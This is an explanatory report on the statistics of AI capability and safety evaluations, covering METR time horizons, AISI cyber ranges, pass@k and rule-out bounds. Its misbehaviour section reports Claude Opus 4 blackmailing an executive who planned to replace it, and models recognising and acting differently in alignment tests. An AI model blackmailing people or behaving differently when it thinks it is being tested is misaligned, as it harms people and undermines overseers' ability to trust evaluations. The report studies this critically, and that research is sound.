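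The 80% horizons depend even more on these choices. Kwa (2026) points out in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that a two-parameter curve can't fit its upper and lower parts separately. A model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

Critics disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons are too short or too long. In Barry's alternative fits, the 80% horizons of recent models rose by as much as 100%. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Careful analyses differ so much that an 80% horizon is too uncertain to support a claim about how reliably a model can do tasks of a given length.

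Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the curve. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for the AI models. An increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A curve that allows for this flat region predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's approach. It also moved some horizons between 2 and 15 minutes outside METR's 95% intervals, but hardly changed the estimates for the strongest models.

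Human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates made without timing fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too long, because tasks whose times are overestimated are more likely to end up at the top of the list. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Repeating the human attempts, unlike repeating the model runs, does reduce the noise in human times. The average of four successful attempts has half the error of one on a logarithmic scale.

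### Why the doubling time is firmer than the horizons

METR's best-known result is that the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. This rate can be right even if every individual horizon is wrong. If the human completion times are all too long by the same factor, so are the horizons, and the doubling time stays the same.

In November, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler tested the effect of uncertainty in human times by carrying it through the whole calculation (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

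The horizons were less stable. Their intervals widened by 14% when the analysis included uncertainty in the human times. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than they should be by the typical difference between testers, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

These checks varied the human times but kept the same tasks. When METR changed the tasks for the 1.1 suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a larger change than any that ErnestScribbler found. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it added them without strict selection rules. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that calculation reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

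An error that grows with task length would also change the estimated doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's example, METR assigns its strongest testers to the hardest tasks, which makes the recorded times for long tasks too short compared with those for short tasks. Horizons would then appear to grow more slowly than they did. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this and has asked METR for it.

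### When models outgrow the suite

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite." No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and the newest models fail relatively few of the tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 already extended to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task.

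To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model passed every run of every task, the data would set no upper limit on h, whether METR ran each task once or a thousand times. A model that passes nearly everything is almost as hard to measure, because the estimate then depends on a handful of failures. Some of those are on short tasks, where failure is better evidence of occasional carelessness or a faulty task than of how the model would do on long projects.

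METR published its next update on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assesses public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and its title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure." According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks directly address the lack of failures, which more runs of the old tasks could not do.

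The open-ended tasks test judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. When staff grade the work, the choice of graders is another source of variation in the results. Running a model again on the same task would show how much its work varies, but not whether different graders would reach the same verdict.

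## What can success on a few heavily repeated tasks show about danger?

METR's time horizons are based on more than 200 tasks, but tests for dangerous abilities often use far fewer. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had taken over a simulated company network. At the time, AISI had two *cyber ranges*, which are practice networks for models to attack, and it ran each leading model on them several times. Results like these could support four claims.

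| Claim | In terms of success probabilities | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | p_i is above 0 | One valid success |
| It does this task at a certain rate | p_i is, for example, about 0.3 | Many runs of the item |
| It does this task reliably | p_i is close to 1 | Many runs, nearly all successful |
| It can do tasks of this kind | p_i is high enough on most items of the kind | Many items |

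People use the word "can" for all four. If a model takes over one simulated network in three runs out of ten, it can do that task, but not reliably. The runs don't show how many other networks it could take over.

A result that supports the first claim is an *existence proof*. One success shows that p_i is above zero, however many other runs fail. This is sometimes enough to make a safety decision. For example, if a company's safety case assumes that its model can't complete a certain attack, a single completed attack refutes the assumption.

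### What makes a single success valid

An existence proof depends on checking that the success was real. The grader may have passed bad work, or the model may have found a shortcut that the real task wouldn't offer. Such problems are common even on established benchmarks. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' SWE-bench Verified solutions that passed the automated tests.

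Heavy repetition makes this problem worse. Suppose a task is impossible for a model, but the grader wrongly passes 1% of failed runs. A single run would have a 99% chance of being graded correctly. Fifty runs would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false success, which an evaluator looking for an existence proof would take as proof that the model can do the task. The evaluator can catch the error by reading the record of the run that passed, which takes far fewer resources than another fifty runs.

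### Three successes in ten, then six

AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", its 32-step corporate network scenario. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The three successes show that the model can do this task, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it succeeds. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate is 7% to 65%.

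AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 26% to 88%. The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to establish that.

*Fisher's exact test* compares two such small samples. Given a total of nine successes in 20 runs, it calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the two checkpoints at least as unevenly as six and three. This would happen 37% of the time (p = 0.37), far above the usual 5% threshold. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

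The earlier checkpoint never completed the industrial control scenario, "Cooling Tower", and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, an exact test that combines the two ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but still above the usual threshold. The Cooling Tower result also shows for the first time that a model can complete that range.

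These rates also depend on the token budget. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. An attacker with a larger budget would probably succeed more often than 3 times in 10. The rate therefore applies only to the budget AISI tested, though the successes do show that the model can also succeed with any larger budget.

### What the ranges say about other networks

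We can't generalize these results to other networks from statistics alone. The newer checkpoint's success rates on the two ranges were 60% and 30%. Treating each range as one data point, a t interval for its average success rate on similar ranges extends 191 percentage points on either side of 45%, so it includes every possible rate from 0% to 100%.

AISI's own conclusion was narrower and relied on knowledge of networks as well as on the runs. It judged that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access. This inference is reasonable because many real companies have weaknesses like those in the range, but security specialists have to establish that fact. AISI also noted that its ranges were easier than real targets because they had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and did not penalize a model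 for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

More runs of The Last Ones would not have answered that question, so AISI spent five months building a different range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes it as AISI's hardest range to date, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

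The results were much clearer than those from The Last Ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A few runs are enough to distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that always fails. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had only three attempts, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.002 for the difference between it and GPT-6.2 Astra.

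Twelve successes in 12 runs still leave an interval of 74% to 100% for the true success rate. For GPT-6 Astra, the lower limit is 72%, counting only finished runs. If one run was unfinished and would have failed, the limit drops to 62%.

Zero Energy settles part of the earlier doubt, because it shows that these models can take over at least one network with serious defenses. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists what it leaves open:

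- The range had automated protection on its machines but no person or AI responding to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and the software patches dated from before September 2026.
- The network was small and had no real users. It also didn't use cloud services to manage logins, as most organizations do.
- A misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
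- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public versions would do.

All 23 successes happened under these conditions. The misconfiguration, for example, is part of the item, so it affects every run the same way and repetition can't average it out. Some conditions may also have limited the models' performance. According to Zorz, AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

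Tests by other organizations show how much the choice of items matters. The AI security company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a set of smaller challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on challenges that simulate network attacks, although it never solved Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on those challenges but only 52% on evading detection, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Evasion would matter most against a team of defenders, which Zero Energy lacked.

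Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This finding and AISI's can both be true, even though AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, because the term covers many kinds of system. Neither organization has sampled enough of them to say what share would withstand attack.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, took the opposite approach and combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead. On The Last Ones, a single cyber range, GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint each succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. The wide set of benchmarks therefore showed a difference between the two models that ten runs on one range did not. But most of those benchmarks measure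 only the skill of building exploits, so the index can't replace a test of a whole attack.

The average success rate over all networks may not be the right measure of danger, because attackers can try many targets and need only one to be weak. Suppose a model could break into only 5% of networks, and succeeded on those in 30% of runs. Its average success rate would be 1.5%, but an attacker who tried 100 randomly chosen networks once each would have a 78% chance of getting into at least one. This calculation depends on the 5%, which an evaluator can estimate only by testing many different networks.

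### When an attacker can try again

Attackers can also retry the same target. Two measures describe what happens over k runs. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of them succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. For a single item with success probability p and independent runs,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.3, ten tries produce at least one success 97% of the time, while ten successes in a row are almost impossible. Someone who wants to break into a network, and loses little when an attempt fails, cares about pass@k. A company that lets an agent handle its payments cares about pass^k, because even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten payments in a row right.

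For The Last Ones, p is uncertain, so pass@10 is uncertain too. If p is 7%, the bottom of the interval for the first checkpoint, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds. If p is at the top of the interval, at least one success is almost certain.

Evaluators usually estimate both measures with a counting formula. If c of m runs on an item succeeded,

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

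pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 3 successes in 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 21 of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. The formula is right on average, but we learn little from it when k is close to m. For k = 10, the only choice is all ten runs, so a single success gives an estimate of 100%.

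Retries help only on items where the model has some chance. Suppose a model has p = 0.6 on half the items in a set and p = 0 on the rest. Putting its average of 30% into the formula gives a pass@10 of 97%. The true figure is about 50%, and more tries cannot raise it above that, because the model almost always solves the first half within ten tries and never solves the second.

This error always goes in the same direction. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so differences between items make the average pass@k lower than the value at the average p. They also make the average pass^k higher. Bjarnason and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified show how large the error can be. The "predicted" columns come from applying the formulas to each agent's average.

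| Agent | Average success rate | pass@5, predicted | pass@5, measured | pass^5, predicted | pass^5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 34.4% | 88% | 52.9% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2 | 63.5% | 99% | 76.2% | 10% | 49.1% |

Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound on an agent's abilities and pass^k a pessimistic one. Measuring either requires repeated runs on each item. An evaluator who runs 500 items once each gets a good estimate of the average, but can't tell from the results whether retries would raise the model's success rate to 53% or to 88%. Repeated runs therefore help in assessing danger if they cover enough different items.

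The formula for pass@k also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't reduce the attacker's later chances. That was true on AISI's early ranges, because alarms had no consequences. On a defended network, each failed attempt might have a 50% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. With p = 0.3, the chance of ever succeeding would then be 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%, even with unlimited attempts. A pass@10 of 97% on an undefended range could therefore greatly overstate the chance of success on a defended network, even if the model's chance on each attempt were the same.

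### Reliability is a separate measurement

Showing that a model is reliable takes more runs than most evaluations include. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are compatible with a failure rate of one in four. To put the lower end of the interval at 99%, AISI would need about 370 successes without a failure, which would cost about $62,000 at the median of $168 per run. People who want to let an agent work without supervision need that reliability, but an attacker who can retry doesn't, so AISI has little reason to pay for the extra runs.

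Researchers at Princeton University have tried to measure reliability directly. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarizes their study, which covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and more than 500 benchmark runs. They used twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
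| Consistency | Whether repeated runs under the same conditions give the same outcome, by similar steps and at a similar cost |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks explicit rules, and how much harm its failures cause |

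The researchers found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. Agents often handled real faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding, but failed when someone phrased the same request differently. Most also couldn't predict which tasks they would fail.

Only consistency requires repeated runs of an identical item. The Princeton team ran each task five times, which is enough to compare agents when results are averaged over many tasks. It is too few to judge any single task, because an agent with a 90% success rate passes all five runs 59% of the time. Measuring robustness requires changing the item, because an agent could succeed in a thousand identical runs and still fail as soon as the wording changed.

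Faulty tasks also distort these metrics. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, predictability scores rose for almost every agent. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks. The newest models in the study are now about a year old.

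A consistent agent can still be dangerous. The same study points out that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage, because people can find those tasks and keep it away from them. But in a test of dangerous abilities, a model that always succeeds at an attack is a greater concern than one that succeeds half the time.

### Misbehavior in a single script

Some safety tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model reads company emails showing that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 of 100 runs.

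The 95% interval for that rate is narrow, at 90% to 99%, but it applies to a single script. Anthropic's researchers had revised their prompts in response to the models' outputs to make harmful behavior more likely, so the script was closer to the worst case they could find than to a randomly chosen office situation. They can't use the rate from a script selected this way to estimate how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, however many times they run it.

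In *Lessons from a Chimp*, also published in 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were impressed by striking anecdotes and readily saw human-like intentions in the animals' behavior. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim, he found that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks proper control conditions and has no clear theory of what scheming is.

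Repetition answers only the first of these criticisms. A behavior seen in 96 of 100 runs is more than an anecdote, but its cause might not be the one the researchers suspect. Control conditions address that problem, and Anthropic used some. In another scenario, where models could leak confidential documents, no model did so when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goals and the company's.

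Defenders of such tests can reply that the tests are existence proofs. One clear case is enough to show that a current model can blackmail someone without being told to, and an artificial setting is no more of a problem than it is in a crash test. This is a good reply to the complaint that the scenario is rare, since engineers would want to know about a brake failure even if it happened only on icy hills.

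But the reply defends only the first of the four claims. It doesn't justify quoting 96% as the model's tendency to blackmail people, though readers may well understand the number that way. It also holds only if the success is valid, meaning that the model was doing what it appeared to be doing. If the model treated the scenario as fiction, the runs show only that it can write a story about blackmail.

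Anthropic's data suggest that the blackmail rate depends heavily on how realistic the script seems. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers sorted these runs by what the model wrote, so they can't be sure that the belief caused the difference.

Newer models make the problem harder. In November 2026, METR researchers used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. According to METR, recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. If a model recognizes a script as a test, it may do so in all 100 runs, and the result will be a precise rate that describes only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.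 Writing 100 different scripts and running each once would at least show whether the behavior depends on one giveaway detail.

### One research task, many participants

The same limit applies when people repeat a task. METR ran a pilot study of *uplift*, or how much AI speeds up human work. It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a script that trains a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, so METR reports a speed-up of 1.8 times.

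Giving every participant the same task is a sensible way to gain precision, because differences between problems would otherwise obscure the difference between the two models. Adding participants would narrow the interval further, but only for the speed-up on this script. Suppose speed-ups vary from task to task by a typical factor of 1.5. Even if 1.8 were exactly right for a typical task, the speed-up on a new one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 (a slowdown) to 4. One task can't show whether the real variation is larger or smaller than the factor assumed here.

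Any conclusion that goes beyond the repeated tasks has to draw on other evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, meaning those with easily checked results. It relied mainly on one such task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, together with a questionnaire that Anthropic had answered and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. The speedrun supports the claim that Mythos 5.2 does very well on that task, but extending the claim to verifiable tasks in general depends largely on information from Anthropic, which built the model.

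## What can failure on a few tasks rule out?

One valid success proves that a model can do a task, but after any number of failures the next run might still succeed. Failures can therefore only put an upper limit on the success rate, and this limit is much lower for the average over the tasks tested than for new tasks of the same kind.

### The bound from zero successes

If a model passes an item with probability p, it fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

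(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten straight failures give a bound of 26%, and 200 give 1.5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which became well known in medicine through a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule when many were reporting no deaths in their endoscopic operations. They recommend it for n above 30. For ten runs it gives 30%, a little above the correct 26%.

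The Clopper–Pearson intervals quoted for AISI's cyber ranges leave 2.5% at each end, so their upper limit after ten failures would be 31%. Only the upper limit matters for a rule-out argument, so the bounds here leave the whole 5% at that end.

A model that fails all ten of its runs may have a success probability of zero, so the upper bound on that probability isn't an estimate of it. Drug companies similarly use the rule of three to state how common a side effect could be if it never appeared in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

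### Twenty tasks, ten runs each

Suppose a model fails all ten runs of each of 20 tasks. The same 200 failures give three different bounds.

| What the claim is about | Number of failures in the formula | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on these 20 tasks | 200 runs | 1.5% |
| Success probability on any one of these tasks | 10 runs | 26% |
| Average success rate on new tasks of the same kind | 20 tasks | 14% |

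Pooling all 200 runs gives 1.5%, which is correct for the average over these 20 tasks but wrong for the other two claims. The model could have a 26% chance of success on one task and no chance on the other 19, which would average 1.3%.

For new tasks, the worst case is a model that always solves a share s of the population and never solves the rest. If the evaluator drew the tasks at random, the chance of drawing 20 that the model can't solve is (1 − s)^20, which falls to 5% when s is 14%. Running each task ten times doesn't change this chance, because the model would fail all ten runs of a task or none. Any other mixture of success probabilities with the same average would be more likely to produce at least one success, so 14% is also the limit for generalized accuracy. If the evaluator had run 200 tasks once each and seen only failures, the limit for new tasks would have been 1.5%.

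Repetition helps rule out tasks that the model solves only occasionally. A task with p = 0.1 produces ten straight failures 35% of the time, but fifty straight failures only 0.5% of the time. The next table shows what share of the task population could have at least a given success probability. Each entry is 14% divided by the chance of at least one success on a task with that probability.

| Runs of each of 20 tasks, all failed | p of at least 0.5 | p of at least 0.1 | p of at least 0.01 |
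|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | no limit | no limit |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | no limit |
| 50 | 14% | 14% | 35% |
| 200 | 14% | 14% | 16% |

The last column matters if an attacker can easily retry, since 100 attempts at p = 0.01 have a 63% chance of at least one success. But repeating the same tasks cannot bring any entry below 14%, so a lower figure would require more tasks.

### Why a 99% claim takes hundreds of tasks

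The same arithmetic applies to claims that a model almost never fails. In METR's note on the limitations of time horizons, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Kwa doesn't show the calculation, but the number matches the rule of three. A model that fails 1% of tasks has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen ones, so 300 passes with no failures are just enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

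METR's current suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. If each band covered one doubling of length, there would be about ten bands between one minute and 16 hours, and METR would need about 3,000 tasks to put 300 in each. A model that passed 30 tasks ten times each would also have 300 passes in a band, but this would show only that it fails fewer than about 10% of tasks of that kind.

The tasks also have to be diverse. Three hundred variations on 30 problems provide little more evidence than 30 distinct tasks, and Kwa warns that a narrow set could miss the type of task the model would fail in actual use. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes human completion times harder to measure.

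Kwa also says that label errors would have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks are broken, so that even a correct solution fails, no model can score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. In a band of 300 tasks, a 99% success rate allows only three failures, and three broken tasks would account for all of them. Few benchmarks have error rates that low. The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found defects in almost a third of its tasks.

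### Rare successes that only repetition finds

Some behaviors are so rare that a few runs almost never show them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. They first took each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1. Another model, trained as a judge, classified each answer as harmful or harmless.

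| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given them to more. With that many samples, though, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 10% of the requests that received only harmless answers.

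Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 by plain sampling takes about 30,000 runs without a success. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

Estimated rate = average of h × (probability under the original model)/(probability under the unsafe version)

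Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Five hundred ordinary runs without a harmful answer would only put the rate below 0.6%.

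Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, and it works well only if the unsafe version of the model produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. It also estimates the rate of harmful answers for only one request at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change that rate by several orders of magnitude, so even a perfect estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

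### Forecasting from a small sample

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) forecast pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for k up to 1,000 from a much smaller number of attempts. They assume that success probabilities across problems follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, choose the α and β that best fit the observed numbers of successes, and average pass@k over that distribution. They also make more attempts on problems with few successes, because results on easy problems are almost no help in estimating pass@k at large k.

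Tests of the method used sets of 100 to 200 programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, and treated the results of 10,000 recorded attempts per problem as the true answer. The method's forecasts were closer to that answer than those of two earlier methods. One fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales and sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%, while the other consistently predicted too few successes at large k.

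How much additional attempts help depends on how success rates are distributed near zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if success rates across problems follow a Beta distribution, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^(−α). A hundred times as many attempts would then cut the unsolved share by 90% if α = 0.5, but by only 37% if α = 0.1. A small sample contains few or no successes on the problems needed to distinguish these cases.

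A Beta distribution also can't represent a task that is impossible for the model. It gives every task some chance of success, so its forecast of pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. If the model has failed every run of every task, the best fit puts all the success probabilities at zero and forecasts no successes for any k. The method therefore can't strengthen the case for ruling out a capability when that case rests entirely on failures. Kazdan and colleagues also assume independent attempts, which excludes attackers who learn from failed attempts, and they had too few samples to check success rates below 1 in 10,000.

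Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead forecast how dangerous the worst of many new requests will be. They generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances and calculated the probability that each request would elicit a particular harmful answer. They used the ten largest probabilities in a small sample to extrapolate how the largest probability grows as the number of requests increases.

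Suppose the worst request in 100 has a success probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests, to about 2.7 for 10,000 and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst request in 100,000 would then succeed about one time in 60.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method assumes that the distribution has a Gumbel tail and that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones. It also needs many items with measurable, nonzero probabilities. With 20 tasks, the ten largest values would be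 half the data set, which is too many to count as a tail.

### A rule-out based on 13 simulated attacks

AI developers use a model's failures on tasks to argue that it is below a dangerous capability level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives enough detail to test this argument. The company defines *critical capability levels* as those at which a model could, without further safeguards, create a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the first cyber level if its help to attackers in high-impact attacks would add expected harm on a severe scale.

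Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested one step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known weakness. That exceeded the alert threshold, which Google DeepMind sets below the critical level as an early warning. Google DeepMind then tested the model on 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. It makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13. The report calls these results preliminary but says they confirm that the model was below the critical level. It gives no probability for that conclusion.

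Thirteen failures give an upper bound of 21% on the model's success rate on new challenges of the same kind, so it might reliably complete as many as a fifth of them. For any single challenge, the bound is 26% if the model made ten attempts and 1.5% if it made 200. The 13 challenges cover seven types of attack, or about two per type, and two failures give an upper bound of 78% for one type.

Google DeepMind can reply that it chose the challenges deliberately. Its staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, asked specialists what each stage had cost, and designed challenges around the skills those attacks required. If a model at the critical level would solve half of such challenges, it would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of failing all 13. If it would solve only a tenth, that chance would be about 25%. Whether failing all 13 rules out the critical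 level therefore depends on what share of such challenges a model at that level would solve, and more attempts at the same challenges can't establish that.

The reply is weaker on another point, because the critical level concerns help to attackers, who don't need the model to complete an attack alone. If a model can solve nearly all the individual steps, an attacker could use it for those and connect them without its help. Zero successes on whole attacks is good evidence against full automation, but much weaker evidence that the model wouldn't save an attacker much time and money.

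The conclusion also drew on other evidence. Cybersecurity experts reviewed the results before deciding, and outside testers found that the model struggled with hard tasks. To be cautious, the company counted two challenges as solved although the model had found unintended shortcuts. It also says it applies a safety margin and treats a model as possibly dangerous when it can't rule out the critical level. The conclusion is reasonable as an expert judgment based on several kinds of evidence, but the result of 0 out of 13 would not be enough to support it alone.

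### How long a rule-out lasts

A model's failure on a few tasks doesn't rule out success by the next model, which may be much better. Given 50 attempts at each of 11 tests of whether a model understands and can exploit its own situation, Gemini 3 Pro solved three. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the new model had a success rate of almost 100% on three tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. The new model performed inconsistently on the other tests, so the company judged that it remained below the alert threshold.

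Google DeepMind relies on a "safety buffer" between tests. If a model is below an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next scheduled test will reach the critical level. One model's failures provide no statistical support for this assumption about the speed of progress. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so the company did additional testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model was more capable, but the company again judged it to be below the critical level.

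Rule-outs have become harder at other companies too. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) found that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because of problems with its analytical rigor. By August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated this kind of risk as low but with less conviction, because its models passed nearly all the tasks in its best task-based evaluations and it could no longer argue from their failures.

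Anthropic's February 2026 policy gives less emphasis to thresholds that a test rules in or out, and more to an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This change is sensible when task sets are small, but it makes the conclusion harder for outsiders to check.

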